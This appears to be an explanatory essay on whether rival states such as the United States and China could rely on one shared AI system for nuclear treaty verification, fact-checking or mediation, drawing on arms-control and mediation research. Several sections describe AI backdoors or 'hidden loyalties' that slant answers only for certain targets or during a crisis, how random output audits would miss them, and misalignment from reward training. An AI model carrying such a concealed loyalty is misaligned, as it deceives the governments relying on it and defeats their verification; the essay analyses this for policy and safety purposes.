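# Whether Rival States Could Ever Trust the Same AI System

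## What it would mean for rival states to trust one AI system

A shared AI is a single AI system that two rival states both rely on for the same task, such as translating a draft agreement, checking a disputed fact, verifying a treaty or mediating a quarrel. American and Chinese companies make most of the leading systems, so if the rivals are the United States and China, one would normally be relying on a system built by the other's companies. Whether that could ever be sensible depends on what trust between states means and on the task.

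Nuclear arms control is a concrete case. New START, the treaty that capped the United States and Russia at 700 deployed long-range missiles and heavy bombers each, expired in February 2026. In November the American, Chinese and Russian presidents promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but there are still no negotiations, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026). In *The 700 Club* (2026), Lewis proposes that all three countries simply pledge to stay at or below 700 and count one another's forces by satellite. By Lewis's figures, China has about 492 missiles and bombers if 150 of its launchers are empty, and about 642 if every launcher holds a missile. Both totals are under the cap, but the extra 150 would use up nearly three-quarters of the room China has left at the lower count.

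It matters whether a silo is full, and satellite images don't always show this. *Inspections without Inspectors* (Morić and Korda, 2025) suggests that states open silo doors and submarine hatches on request while a satellite passes overhead. Even then, the images can be ambiguous. In one of the paper's own examples, a commercial image of a submarine with its tubes open, sharp to about 30 centimetres, shows five bumps that could be loaded missile canisters or protective water seals. A state could also cheat by putting an inflatable dummy in an empty silo or a covering over a full one.

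Suppose Washington and Beijing agreed to put such images to one AI system, made by an American company, and to treat its answer as the finding. In Morić and Korda's more limited scheme, software counts bombers on airfields and flags unusual activity, while a joint body of the parties handles disputes. Going further is attractive because two national teams of analysts can look at the same five bumps and reach opposite conclusions, each convenient for its own government. A single reading that both governments had agreed to accept would end the argument, but China would be accepting it from an American system.

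### The jobs a shared AI could do

Article 33 of the UN Charter (*Chapter VI*) lists peaceful ways to settle a dispute, among them "negotiation, enquiry, mediation, conciliation, arbitration, judicial settlement". The list runs roughly from talks that the parties control to rulings that bind them. The possible jobs of a shared AI can be ordered in a similar way.

Translating and drafting are the roles that require the least trust. Each government has linguists who can compare the two versions, so a slanted translation does harm only if nobody on the disadvantaged side notices it. *AI and the Future of Mediation*, by Atalan, Jensen and Reynolds, draws on a workshop with more than 45 mediators and technology experts and includes translating and synthesizing information among the ways AI could help.

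A fact-checker uses evidence that both sides can examine to answer a narrow question, such as whether a missile test took place on a given day. This is close to what the Charter calls enquiry. Either government can still contest the answer, although a wrong answer may force that government to defend itself in public.

A treaty verifier decides whether a state is keeping its promises, as in the silo case. Wrongly reporting a silo as full could lead the United States to load more warheads onto its own missiles, and wrongly reporting one as empty would leave real missiles out of the count. Human analysts cannot settle the hard images, so there may be no independent way to check the system's answers on them.

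A mediator passes information between the parties and proposes terms but cannot impose them. The United Nations (2012), in its guidance for mediators, defines mediation as help from a third party that the disputants have consented to. A mediator needs more trust than a verifier, even though either side can walk out, because of the information it may hold. Knowing each side's reservation point, meaning the worst terms that side would still accept, helps a mediator find a deal. But a mediator that knew both points could steer the settlement towards one of them without the losing side ever finding out. Atalan and colleagues think AI's most credible role is to assist human mediators, who keep control of the judgement and the process.

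The top role is the arbiter, a third party whose ruling both sides have agreed to accept. Even specialists in commercial disputes hesitate to give AI this role. *FutureDR.org*, an account of a June 2025 conference in The Hague, describes a debate on a motion that was meant to be bold but still excluded the central work of judging, since it would have required tribunals to use AI "for all tasks other than the core tasks of an arbitrator".

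The order is only a rough guide. A verifier of nuclear forces has more riding on it than a mediator in a fishing dispute.

### Trust as exposed reliance

Philosophers mostly treat trust as reliance with something added. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust*, people who trust someone accept being vulnerable to that person and rely on them to be both competent and willing to do what is wanted. In international relations, Andrew Kydd defines trust as the belief that the other side prefers mutual cooperation to exploiting one's own side (quoted in Wheeler 2008). Aaron Hoffman defines it as an actor's perception that it may safely delegate control over its interests to others, as given in E-International Relations' *Does Cooperation at the International Level Require Trust?*

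Considine (2015), in *'Back to the rough ground!'*, doubts that "trust" names any one stable thing, and argues that the Reagan White House used talk of trust strategically, to tie nuclear arms control to human rights. A government that calls a foreign AI untrustworthy may likewise be making a political demand. A definition is still necessary, and Hoffman's fits best because a state would be delegating control to the AI. Kydd's definition concerns the rival's preferences, and a shared AI would be most useful to states that lack the belief Kydd describes.

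A state trusts a shared AI system when it acts on the system's output even though a wrong or slanted output would hurt the state and it could not be sure of catching the fault in time.

Verified assurance is different from trust. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses "verification" to mean anything that makes one party more confident that the other is keeping to the agreement, usually because it would expose a breach. If China could recheck every reading of every silo, it would not need to trust the system. In practice, verification reduces the risk but does not eliminate it. The negotiators of New START settled on eighteen on-site inspections as enough for "effective verification", a number that Morić and Korda call neither sacred nor immutable. Each side accepted the risk of what the inspections could not cover.

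A state can also use an AI system without trusting it. A Chinese ministry that has an American model summarise a document, and then has its own staff reread the original, risks very little if the summary is wrong.

A state can believe that an AI system is competent and still not trust it. Beijing might think an American system reads satellite images better than any human analyst and refuse to use it for that reason, because such a skilled system could also be good at misleading. Philosophers often say that an alarm clock can disappoint its owner but cannot betray anyone. An AI system may be more like the clock than like a person, but a state that relies on it could still be betrayed by the people who built it and run it.

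Jacovi, Miller and colleagues (2020), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, add that trust in an AI is always trust that it will keep to some contract, and that the contract has to be explicit. They imagine a model that is right only half the time but whose errors follow a known pattern, so its users can trust it on the cases where it tends to be right. In the silo case, the contract might be to answer "full", "empty" or "cannot tell", with the same threshold of doubt for both countries. Jacovi, Miller and colleagues also distinguish warranted from unwarranted trust, so whether two governments could come to trust a system is a separate question from whether they would be right to. They add that distrust is more than missing trust because it includes a belief that the other party may act against one's interests, and a state would start with that belief about a rival's AI.

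### Why both sides must rely on it, and know that they do

If only Washington relied on the system, its finding that a Chinese silo was full would amount to one more American accusation. If both governments privately trusted the system but neither knew that the other did, each would expect its rival to reject any unwelcome finding and would keep planning for the worst case. A finding could settle a dispute only if both governments relied on the system, each knew that the other did, each knew that the other knew, and so on. Game theorists call this common knowledge.

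States have a similar arrangement for cameras under the Open Skies Treaty. According to *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025), the treaty lets countries fly observation aircraft over one another's territory, but only with certified sensors of a predetermined resolution, so both sides know what the cameras can see.

A third party that both sides accept could serve the same purpose. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), a paper on policing AI development, concludes that an inspector trusted by all the major powers is extremely difficult to find or create, and proposes tamper-resistant devices on AI chips instead. A shared AI would similarly put a machine in the third party's place.

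### How a language model comes to behave as it does

A language model is a program that takes in text (many also take images) and computes which piece of text is likely to come next. The computation uses billions of adjustable numbers called weights, which start out random. In the main phase of training, called pretraining, the developer's computers feed the program passages from a huge collection of web pages, books and code, compare its guess at the next fragment with the real one, and adjust the weights slightly to make the real one more probable. After an enormous number of repetitions, the weights encode grammar, facts, and many of the habits and opinions of the people who wrote the text. No one writes these in as rules or can find them by reading through the weights.

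At this point the model can continue a text but is a poor assistant. Fine-tuning trains the same weights further on a smaller, chosen set of material. The developer may train the model to imitate good answers, or have people score competing answers and train the model to produce the kind that scores well. The second method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Fine-tuning can cost a tiny fraction of what pretraining costs, and anyone with a copy of the weights and suitable computers can do it. For the silo task, a company might fine-tune its model on thousands of labelled pictures, and someone would have to decide how to label the unclear ones.

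The finished model runs on a host's computers. The host can add standing instructions that users never see, and it controls which documents and tools the model can use. Someone could bias the result at several points.

| Stage | Who can act there | What they can affect |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting text for pretraining | The builder; outsiders who publish a great deal online | Whose account of events the model meets most often |
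| Fine-tuning | The builder; people who write or score answers; anyone who obtains the weights | Which answers count as good; concealed behaviour that a chosen cue sets off |
| Running the system | The host; an intruder in its network | Unseen instructions, access, records of each side's questions |
| Submitting evidence | Either state | Images or documents made to fool the model |
| Updating | The builder and the host | Any of the above, after an inspection has ended |

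### Five ways it could fail one side

National bias is a measurable tendency of a model's answers to favour one country's positions, whether or not anyone intended it. If American analysts who had long suspected Chinese silos of being full labelled the training pictures, the model could learn their bias as it learned to interpret the pictures. Researchers can test for this bias by asking the model matched questions about different countries and comparing the answers.

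A hidden loyalty is a deliberately planted and concealed tendency to advance one party's interests. The system might read images honestly for years and slant its answers only for one silo field, or only during a crisis. Ordinary bias should leave traces across many answers, but the designer of a hidden loyalty would try to leave none. It is far from settled how reliably an audit (a structured search for hidden or unwanted behaviour) would find it.

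The system could also leak secrets, through the host's records or through what it tells the other side. An article in War on the Rocks, drawing on Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, explains that the access that reassures a state about a rival's compliance can also reveal weaknesses to exploit in a later crisis or war. Evidence can be as sensitive as the weapons, because it can reveal what a state's satellites can see. In 2019 Donald Trump posted a classified photograph of a failed Iranian launch, and outside analysts used the angle and the shadows to work out which American satellite had probably taken it. They also worked out that it could resolve details of about 10 centimetres. Morić and Korda think images that sharp could probably show whether a silo is loaded, given good conditions and some cooperation. They also point out that states can share commercial pictures without revealing what spy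 satellites can do, but the five ambiguous bumps came from commercial pictures at 30 centimetres. The choice between sharper images and ones that are safe to share may get easier, since one company has had a licence to sell 10-centimetre images since 2021.

Whoever hosts and updates a model can control it even if the model itself has no flaw. A host in the rival's territory can slow the service, cut it off in a crisis or replace the model with another version. Unlike a certified camera on an aircraft, which stays much the same from one flight to the next, a model in a data centre can change overnight, so the version that inspectors examined in March may not be the one running in June.

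The remaining danger is misalignment, in which a model behaves in ways its builder did not intend. Training strengthens whatever scores well, which is not always what the developer wanted. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), which examines how the United States could reassure its adversaries about its use of powerful AI, acknowledges that techniques such as reinforcement learning from human feedback sometimes fail to produce the intended behaviour. If the people scoring answers preferred confident ones, the silo model might learn to answer "full" or "empty" when it should answer "cannot tell". Such an error could affect either country, and the American government would have no more warning of it than the Chinese government.

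## The argument that mutual distrust rules out a shared AI

A sceptic can turn the danger of hidden loyalties and foreign hosts into a short argument that no shared AI is possible:

1. A shared AI settles nothing unless both states rely on it.
2. A state that relies on the system suffers if the system secretly serves the rival.
3. Whoever builds, hosts or updates the system could make it serve the rival, and the other state could not rule that out.
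4. For every possible builder, host or inspector, at least one of the two states has reason to suspect it.
5. No state will run that risk for what the AI offers.

If all five premises are true, no system is acceptable to both states. The first is hard to deny, but the other four are easier to dispute.

### Why every candidate is suspect

US-Chinese relations give the fourth premise a good deal of support. In *Inflection Point in an Era of Distrust*, Xiao (2026), deputy director of the security research centre CISS at Tsinghua University in Beijing, writes that both governments judge any proposal to cooperate on AI first by whether it helps the other side. Xiao thinks AI makes the suspicion worse because it is opaque and changes quickly, and calls "strategic mutual trust" in AI unrealistic for now. CISS also describes how the release of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model close to the American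 frontier, intensified a debate in Washington over whether Chinese firms had copied abilities from American models. The US Treasury secretary raised the possibility of sanctions, and China's commerce ministry complained of "AI hegemonism".

The suspicion extends to hardware. According to *If you can't trust then verify*, a blog post about policing data centres, decades of arms-control talks never produced a chip design both the United States and Russia would trust, because each feared that the other's spies had hidden something in it.

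Some computer scientists hope to give the role of trusted third party to a machine. Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues (2025), in *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference*, propose that the parties agree in advance on a model, the exact instruction it will receive, and the permitted inputs and outputs. For the silo problem, the inputs might be satellite images and the only permitted outputs "full", "empty" and "cannot tell". The model would keep no memory between uses. A host could leak far less secret information through a system that can only give one of three answers.

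But a corrupted model can do harm with only one of those answers, and the proposal assumes that someone has already checked the model for backdoors. It also requires the parties to choose a host they all trust. Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, built a working prototype along these lines, which assumes that everyone trusts the chip maker, "e.g., Intel or Nvidia", both of which are American companies. These designs usefully reduce what a state has to take on trust, but Beijing could still object to what remains.

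### How much suspicion a state can tolerate

The third premise is only that a state cannot rule out corruption. Governments often accept risks they cannot rule out, as the United States and Russia did when they agreed to limited inspections under New START. The fifth premise therefore has to be about the amount of risk.

A simple model shows which amounts matter. Let *G* be what a state gains from relying on an honest system, compared with doing without it. Let *L* be what it loses by relying on a corrupted one, and *p* the chance, in that state's own estimation, that the system is corrupt. Relying on the system is worth (1 − *p*)*G* − *pL* on average, which is positive when

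*p* < *G* / (*G* + *L*).

If *G* is 10 and *L* is 90, the threshold is 10%. A state that puts the probability of corruption at 5% can expect to gain 5 on average from using the system, and one that puts it at 20% can expect to lose 10. If the state can check each output before acting on it, a corrupted system mostly wastes its analysts' time, and *L* might fall to 5. The threshold would then rise to 67%, so the state could expect to gain from using the system even if it thought the system was more likely corrupt than not.

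The numbers are invented, and a government that fears a catastrophe more than it values an equally large gain would set its threshold lower. Still, in this model, distrust alone doesn't rule out a shared AI. The sceptic also has to show that *L* is large compared with *G*.

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) use similar reasoning to argue that rivals can cooperate without near-certainty. They consider a race to build superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly every mental task. In their illustration, each state gets a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Holding back therefore gains a state 8 if its rival is honest and loses it 1 if the rival is cheating, so it is the better choice whenever the chance of cheating is below 8/9. A state should cooperate even if it thinks that chance is 85%.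 Katzke and Futerman conclude that verification could be "far from perfect" and still be enough.

A shared AI probably offers a much less favourable ratio of gain to risk. Katzke and Futerman assume that the AI race could end in war or in nobody controlling the AI, so a state has little left to lose by trusting its rival. By contrast, a state that rejects a shared AI for assessing missile silos only faces continued disputes about them.

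Both states must also put the risk below their thresholds. Suppose the stakes are the same for each, and both have a threshold of 10%. Washington puts the chance that an American-built system secretly serves China at 1%, while Beijing puts the chance that it serves the United States at 30%. Beijing would reject this system even if Washington's estimate fell to zero. Moving the project to a Chinese company might reverse the two estimates. Both governments could accept a system if each saw an 8% chance that it secretly served the other, although Washington would trust it less than the American one. If the stakes differ, the less suspicious state may be the one that refuses, because it has more to lose and so a lower threshold.

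Suspicion can also grow after the system goes into use. According to another Tsinghua CISS text, people may mistake a technical failure for a deliberate act when trust is low. Suppose Beijing initially sees a 5% chance that the system is corrupt, and that on a hard image an honest system makes an error damaging to China 2% of the time and a corrupt one 20% of the time. Out of 1,000 such systems, 50 would be corrupt and 10 of those would make the error, as would 19 of the 950 honest ones. After a single such error, Beijing should put the chance that the system is corrupt at 10 in 29, or about 34%, which could be enough to end the arrangement even if the system was honest.

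### Outputs a state can check for itself

The second premise treats all reliance as equally dangerous, but the harm a corrupted system can do depends on what it produces.

The safest case is a formal proof, which is written in such small steps that a simple program can check each one. Each government can run its own copy of that program, and if the proof passes, it makes no difference who built the AI that found it. The governments would still have to agree that the formal statement means what they intend. Asking an AI for output that governments can check can make other tasks safer too. Shumailov and colleagues asked an older Google model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, whether colourings of random networks gave linked points different colours. It was right only 35% of the time, but it more often wrote a correct program to do the checking. Two governments could each read such a program and run it on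 their own machines, but they would have to trust the model if it only answered "yes".

Draft treaty text, like a translation, is nearly as safe, because each side will read it before anyone signs. A claim that cites a satellite image can be checked only some of the time. If the AI reports a new row of silos and gives the coordinates, both governments can look for them. If it reports that five bumps on a submarine are missile canisters, the image may not show whether it is right.

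Judgements of the rival's intentions are at the other end. If the system judges whether a large Chinese naval exercise is the start of an attack on Taiwan, no one can check the answer in time to use it. Even afterwards, if no attack came, Washington would not know whether the warning had been false or whether its own response had deterred Beijing. For this kind of output, *L* stays close to its full value.

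One weakness of checking is that people can verify what the system reports more easily than they can detect what it leaves out. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* suggests that inspectors could direct AI agents to read through an AI company's records and flag possible violations for further review. An inspector would lose only an afternoon to a false flag, but if a corrupted agent didn't flag a real violation, inspectors would have nothing to review.

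The other weakness is that checking uses up some of the gain. If Chinese analysts had to study every image as carefully as they would have without the AI, *G* would be close to zero. A shared AI is therefore best suited to tasks whose answers are hard to find but easy to confirm, such as a proof or the location of one new silo in thousands of square kilometres of desert. Imperfect checks help too. If analysts caught nine out of ten slanted answers, *L* would fall from 90 to about 9 and the threshold would rise to 53%, ignoring the effort spent on checking.

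The second premise is therefore weak for proofs, drafts and cited evidence but strong for judgements of intent. This is a problem for supporters of a shared AI, because they wanted a single reading of the difficult silo images, and interpreting those images requires judging intent.

### Inspection between states that distrust each other

When each side suspects the other of corrupting anything they share, both may also have a reason to inspect it. *If you can't trust then verify* recalls that American inspectors spent two decades outside a Russian missile factory, X-raying any container large enough to hold a banned missile, while Russian inspectors did the same in Utah. Barnett and Abeyta likewise make verification central to the agreement they propose in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, because the parties would not trust each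 other. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* even plans for states that spend billions of dollars on defeating the checks. Some of its methods rely on lies being hard to hide rather than on the inspected state's honesty.

The blog post describes one way to do this for AI, based on a draft by Naci Cankaya. A glass splitter copies the light signals leaving a data centre, and the inspecting state's computer records a fingerprint of every output. The inspecting state then picks outputs to audit, and its own computer in a sealed room reruns the model on the original input and compares the fingerprints. Neither state has to trust the other's chips. If *n* randomly chosen outputs all pass, the inspecting state can be 95% sure that fewer than 3/*n* of the outputs are bad. That limit is 1% after 300 checks and 0.03% after 10,000.

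Cankaya designed this to police what a rival does with its own computers, and the scheme is still at an early stage. Applied to a shared AI, it would answer part of the third premise. The rerun would expose a host that secretly swapped the model for another version, because the answers would differ, but it would miss a hidden loyalty planted by the builder, because the agreed model would give the same slanted answer both times. Random checks are also unlikely to help if the model lies only in a crisis, since ten thousand checks on a million outputs would have a 1% chance of including the one that mattered. Inspectors could recheck every important answer, but they would still need a way to know what the right answer was.

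There is also a political obstacle. Xiao writes that Western governments tend to think rules and transparency can build trust gradually, whereas Chinese diplomacy more often treats trust as a condition for cooperation. If that is right, Washington might see mutual inspection as a way to build trust, while Beijing might not want to discuss it until trust exists. This is a generalisation about two diplomatic cultures, though, and Xiao still favours limited technical cooperation, such as exchanging information about AI accidents.

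### One AI for each side

Another reply is that the two states don't need to share a system. Each could bring its own AI, and the two systems could work together under agreed rules. Neither government would have to rely on a system it suspected of serving the other, so the fourth premise would no longer matter. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) recommends something similar for AI policy in general. It thinks binding agreements between the United States and China are probably out of reach for now and suggests that each country make progress on safety separately, in parallel with the other.

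In the silo case, both states could give the same images to their own systems and seal the answers until both were in. Suppose the American system leans towards "full" and the Chinese one towards "empty". If both report that a silo is empty, the finding is quite convincing, because the American system has answered against its lean. This could resolve many cases without a shared AI. The systems are most likely to disagree about images like the five bumps, and when they do, the two governments are in the same position as with two teams of analysts, without the tie-breaker a shared AI could provide.

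In *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) suggest a compromise between one shared AI and two separate ones. The two countries would merge leading laboratories and train one base model together, then fine-tune an American and a Chinese version of it. The proposal is meant to stop either country from falling dangerously behind, not to settle disputes. If the two versions were used to settle disputes, their common base would remove some reasons for them to disagree, but a fault planted in the base could end up in both.

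There is some experimental evidence that using separate AIs can produce worse results than sharing one. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a single AI agent serving everybody with a team in which each person had their own agent, on everyday jobs where people's requests competed for something scarce. In one test, urgent patients needed appointments at a fully booked clinic, and the facts about each patient arrived over several calls. Success meant booking the urgent patient in time and finding a new slot for whoever lost theirs. With OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol, the single agent succeeded in 93% of cases and the team in 57%. With Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, the figures were 85% and 70%.

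When every agent received the same three rules, such as to finish the booking before ending the call, the Opus 5 teams rose from 70.5% to 95.3% across all the clinic scenarios, passing the single agent's 84.3%. In another test, where researchers shared a computing budget, adding an agent to lead the team also helped. But a lead agent for rival states would itself be a shared AI, and two governments could more easily agree on written rules. These results may overstate how well two separate AIs would work together, because the clinic's agents had no reason to deceive one another, and an American and a Chinese system might have many.

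Rules have done less for AI agents that bargain. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) found that AI negotiators could work out what the other side valued but did not reliably use it to get better deals, and that opening offers heavily influenced the final terms. Requiring the agents to state what they wanted in return for each concession did not make the agreements more efficient. Unequal ability is also a problem. In *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), which had AI agents haggle over consumer goods, larger versions of the Chinese model Qwen got better deals both as buyers and as sellers. A government with the weaker AI could get a worse deal even if its system were perfectly loyal.

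Rival states that each rely on their own AI also give up a confidential mediator. *TASRA* (2023), a survey of large-scale risks from AI, describes two countries that would benefit from a treaty but cannot agree on terms, and proposes experiments in which one AI mediator assists both sides. Hörner, Morelli and Squintani (2015), in *Mediation and Peace*, show mathematically why a mediator who hears both sides in private can be useful. Suppose two states dispute territory worth 10, and a war would destroy 3 of it. A strong state would get the remaining 7 by fighting a weak state, but only 3.5 by fighting another strong one. It would therefore reject an even split of 5 if it knew its rival was weak, but accept if it thought the chance of weakness was below about 43%.

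A mediator can keep the strong side uncertain by sometimes proposing an even split when its rival is weak. The weak side then has less reason to bluff, because admitting its weakness to the mediator doesn't necessarily reveal it to the rival. Two national AIs, each loyal to its own state, cannot easily do the same, since anything the weak side's AI discloses goes to a system that works for the rival. In Hörner and colleagues' model, the mediator prevents more wars than one or two rounds of direct talks when war is very destructive or the sides know little about each other's strength.

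The advantage may be smaller in practice. In *Mediating Conflict in the Lab* (Casella, Friedman and Perez Archila, 2020), people played a version of this game, either talking directly or through a computer programmed to mediate in the theoretically best way. Players were more honest with the computer, and more willing to admit that they were weak, but they reached peace no more often. The best outcome depends on nearly everyone telling the truth, and even a few lies give strong players a reason to reject some of the even splits. If governments behaved like these players, they would lose little by giving up the mediator.

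## Whether an AI needs more trust than a human mediator

States often let outsiders mediate their disputes. Hörner and colleagues cite a count in which mediators took part in 30% of international crises between 1918 and 2001, and in 46% of those from 1990 onwards. Many of these mediators had interests of their own, and the disputants knew it. Governments that accept such mediators may be asking too much of an AI if they insist on proof that it favours nobody, though human mediators may have something that an AI lacks.

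### Algeria and the Vatican

In November 1979 Iranian militants seized the American embassy in Tehran, and Iran held 52 Americans for 444 days. By late 1980 Iran was ready to bargain but refused to meet American officials, so Algerian diplomats carried terms between the two. The United States accepted Algeria as a mediator even though it was hardly neutral. Iran's new rulers respected Algeria's revolutionary past, and the Algerian embassy in Washington had looked after Iranian interests since the United States broke off relations with Iran. The Algerians questioned American negotiators about what a president could legally promise, then explained those limits in Tehran. In December Iran demanded $24 billion in deposits and guarantees, and a month later it settled for a transfer of about $8 billion. Algerian persuasion was probably only part of the reason, since Iran was at war with Iraq and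 a new American president was about to take office.

The deal also limited how much the two sides had to trust each other. The United States moved the money into an account at the Bank of England in the name of Algeria's central bank. The Algerian bank would release it only when Algeria certified that the hostages had left Iran. Algeria issued the terms as its own declarations, and the United States and Iran agreed to them separately, so neither had to sign a document with the other.

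The Vatican's case began with a failed arbitration. Argentina and Chile both claimed three small islands at the mouth of the Beagle Channel, near the southern tip of South America, and had agreed to accept a court's ruling. In 1977 the court gave the islands to Chile. Argentina rejected the ruling and prepared to invade in December 1978. Pope John Paul II sent Cardinal Antonio Samorè, and within weeks both governments had renounced force and asked the Vatican to mediate. Two years later the Pope proposed that Chile keep the islands and that Argentina get rights in the surrounding sea. Chile accepted, but Argentina's military rulers did not. In 1984, after Argentina had lost the Falklands War and returned to democracy, the two countries finally signed a treaty, which still gave Chile the islands.

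Argentina accepted from a mediator much of what it had refused from an arbiter, although its change of government probably mattered more than the Vatican's skill. The Vatican kept Argentina and Chile talking for six years. Both countries were largely Catholic, and a government that defied the Pope risked offending its own public. A government that ignored software would not run that risk. Software also cannot hold $8 billion or fly hostages home.

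### Why a mediator who only wants peace is hard to believe

Mediators often warn one side in a dispute that the other will fight unless it is given a concession. In *Which Side Are You On?*, Kydd (2003) asks when the side being warned should believe the mediator. After Argentina seized the Falklands in 1982, the American secretary of state, Alexander Haig, sent an envoy to tell Argentina's leader, General Galtieri, that Britain would fight. "Why are you telling me this?" Galtieri replied. "The British won't fight." The warning was true, but Haig sympathised with Britain and would have had reason to give it even if it were false.

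In 1999 the Russian envoy Viktor Chernomyrdin took a similar message about a NATO ground invasion to Serbia's leader, Slobodan Milosevic, who accepted NATO's terms. Kydd argues that Milosevic accepted because Russia was on Serbia's side and would not have urged a concession it thought unnecessary. Kydd also cites an analyst who doubts that Russia was still on Serbia's side by then, or that the invasion threat mattered much.

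More surprisingly, Kydd argues that a neutral mediator has much the same problem as Haig. In Kydd's illustration, with the numbers multiplied by 100, state A holds 60 units of disputed land and state B holds 40. If they fought, A would end up with 40 on average and B with 60, and the war would cost A the equivalent of another 30. B's cost is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 40, and only B knows it. There is a 50% chance that it is below 20, in which case B would rather fight than keep what it has.

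A makes one offer, and B either accepts it or goes to war. Before that, a mediator has evidence about B's willingness to fight, which is right 60% of the time, and advises A. If A believes the advice and makes the offer that suits it best, the results are these:

| What the evidence suggests | What the mediator tells A | Land A keeps if B accepts | Chance of war | A's average result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
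| B would back down | B would back down | 50 | 20% | 42.0 |
| B would back down | B would fight | 41.7 | 3% | 40.6 |
| B would fight | B would fight | 41.7 | 5% | 40.1 |
| B would fight | B would back down | 50 | 30% | 38.0 |

A mediator who cares only about preventing war will always tell A that B would fight, even when the evidence suggests otherwise, because the warning lowers the chance of war. A can work this out, so it ignores the warning. A mediator who shares A's interests does better by being honest whatever the evidence suggests, so A can believe it. In this example, a mediator who dreads war as much as A does must value A's land at least 78% as much as A does to be believed. Above 138%, the mediator would hide real dangers to spare A a concession.

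Even believable advice doesn't lower the average chance of war here. Across both kinds of evidence it is 12.5%, the same as with no mediator, though A makes better-judged offers. If the evidence were right 90% of the time, Kydd's formulas imply that honest advice would cut the average chance of war to 5%, and the mediator would need to value A's land only 17% as much as A does. An AI that read the evidence better than diplomats could therefore have less sympathy for the listener, but it would still need some, because when the evidence suggested that B would back down, a false warning would still cut the chance of war from 10% to zero.

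On this reasoning, Beijing should discount an American-built system's warning that the United States will fight, much as Galtieri discounted Haig's. A system trained only to produce agreements would be no more believable.

### Vouching for the other side

Mediators also reassure each side that the other will keep its promises. Kydd (2005), in *The Honest Broker*, found that bias ruins the credibility of these reassurances, at least when the mediator handles only a single deal.

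Suppose one state would keep a deal but doubts that a second state would. A mediator values a deal that both keep at 10, no deal at 0, and a deal on which one side cheats at −10. If the second state has an 80% chance of being honest, vouching for it is worth 6 on average, so the mediator vouches. If the chance is 30%, vouching is worth −4, so the mediator doesn't. Its endorsement is therefore evidence that the second state is honest. A mediator that doesn't mind cheating would vouch for any state. One that favours the second state might even welcome its cheating, so the first state has no reason to listen.

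Kydd's ideal mediator for this task wants a moderate settlement, would rather see no deal than see either side exploited, and does not fear war so much that it would lie to avoid one. The Vatican seems closer to this ideal than Algeria. Kydd also considers a repeated version of the game, in which a mediator loses all future work if it vouches for a state that then cheats. In the published version of the paper, Kydd (2006) concludes that wanting to keep a reputation for honesty can overcome a limited amount of bias or indifference.

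Studies of actual mediation do not settle whether bias helps. Beber (2012), in *International Mediation, Selection Effects, and the Question of Bias*, argues that biased mediators are relatively ineffective, and that the mediators most likely to resolve a dispute tend not to take it on. If so, a simple comparison of past cases could mislead, because the best mediators would be missing from many of them. Rauchhaus (2006), in *Asymmetric Information, Mediation, and Conflict Management*, combines a model with statistics and finds that impartial mediators generally do better. Part of this dispute is about definitions. Kydd calls mediators unbiased if they don't care who gets what, whereas Rauchhaus's neutral mediator does care and prefers an outcome between what the two sides want.

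Menninga (2024), in *Bias and balance in civil war mediation*, cites another distinction that Savun (2008) makes. A mediator may be friendly to one side, or may be friendlier to that side than to the other. Savun argues that the second kind of bias matters more for the outcome. An American AI company with customers in the United States and China might be friendly to China and still be much closer to Washington.

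Menninga's own study covers mediation attempts in civil wars between 1989 and 2005. Almost half of the attempts involved several mediators. Teams that included a friend of each side were more likely to get an agreement, but only when the team was small. Similarly, a rival state might believe an American system and a Chinese one together even if it would believe neither alone. The comparison is loose, because in a civil war one side is usually a government and the other a rebel group that may have to disarm.

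### What a mediator can do without enforcement

Kydd's mediators have their own information. Hörner and colleagues study a mediator who knows only what the two sides disclose in private and cannot enforce anything. They find that such a mediator can prevent as many wars as an arbiter whose rulings are binding.

Take the earlier example of territory worth 10, where a strong state gets 7 by fighting a weak one, which gets nothing, and 3.5 by fighting another strong one. Suppose each state has a 50% chance of being strong. Hörner and colleagues' formulas then give the mediator these rules:

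- If both states report that they are weak, propose an even split.
- If only one reports that it is strong, propose 7 for it and 3 for the other five times in eight, and an even split the other three times.
- If both report that they are strong, propose an even split half the time, and otherwise walk out, which leads to war.

A weak state then gets 4.375 on average whether it tells the truth or bluffs, so it has no reason to bluff. The chance of peace is 87.5%, compared with at most 80% in a single round of direct talks where both sides are honest. An arbiter who could impose a settlement would also reach 87.5%, by splitting 6.25 to 3.75 when only one state is strong. The strong state would reject that split if it could, so the mediator gets the same average by choosing at random between two proposals that the strong state will accept.

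These results depend on the third rule. If the mediator never walked out, a weak state that bluffed would get 5.625 on average, and weak states would stop reporting honestly. Yet when both sides report that they are strong, the mediator knows that both would accept an even split, so walking out causes a war it could have prevented. A human mediator who wanted peace would be strongly tempted to stay. Hörner and colleagues accept that if mediators cannot commit to quitting, mediation may be no better than direct talks. Kydd had already objected that the mediator in such theories is "an automaton", whereas real mediators want to prevent conflict.

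### Could demonstrable honesty replace an interest?

An AI could be that automaton. Two governments could agree on the rules, have engineers from both sides check them, and let the software draw random numbers from a source neither could predict. If the rules required it to walk out half the time, it would do so, because it would have no wish to save the talks.

If the software ended the talks, the governments might restart it or call in a human mediator, since few leaders would accept a war because of a random number. If both governments expected this, the threat of ending the talks would no longer deter bluffing. In any case, the computer mediator in Casella and colleagues' experiment did not make peace more likely.

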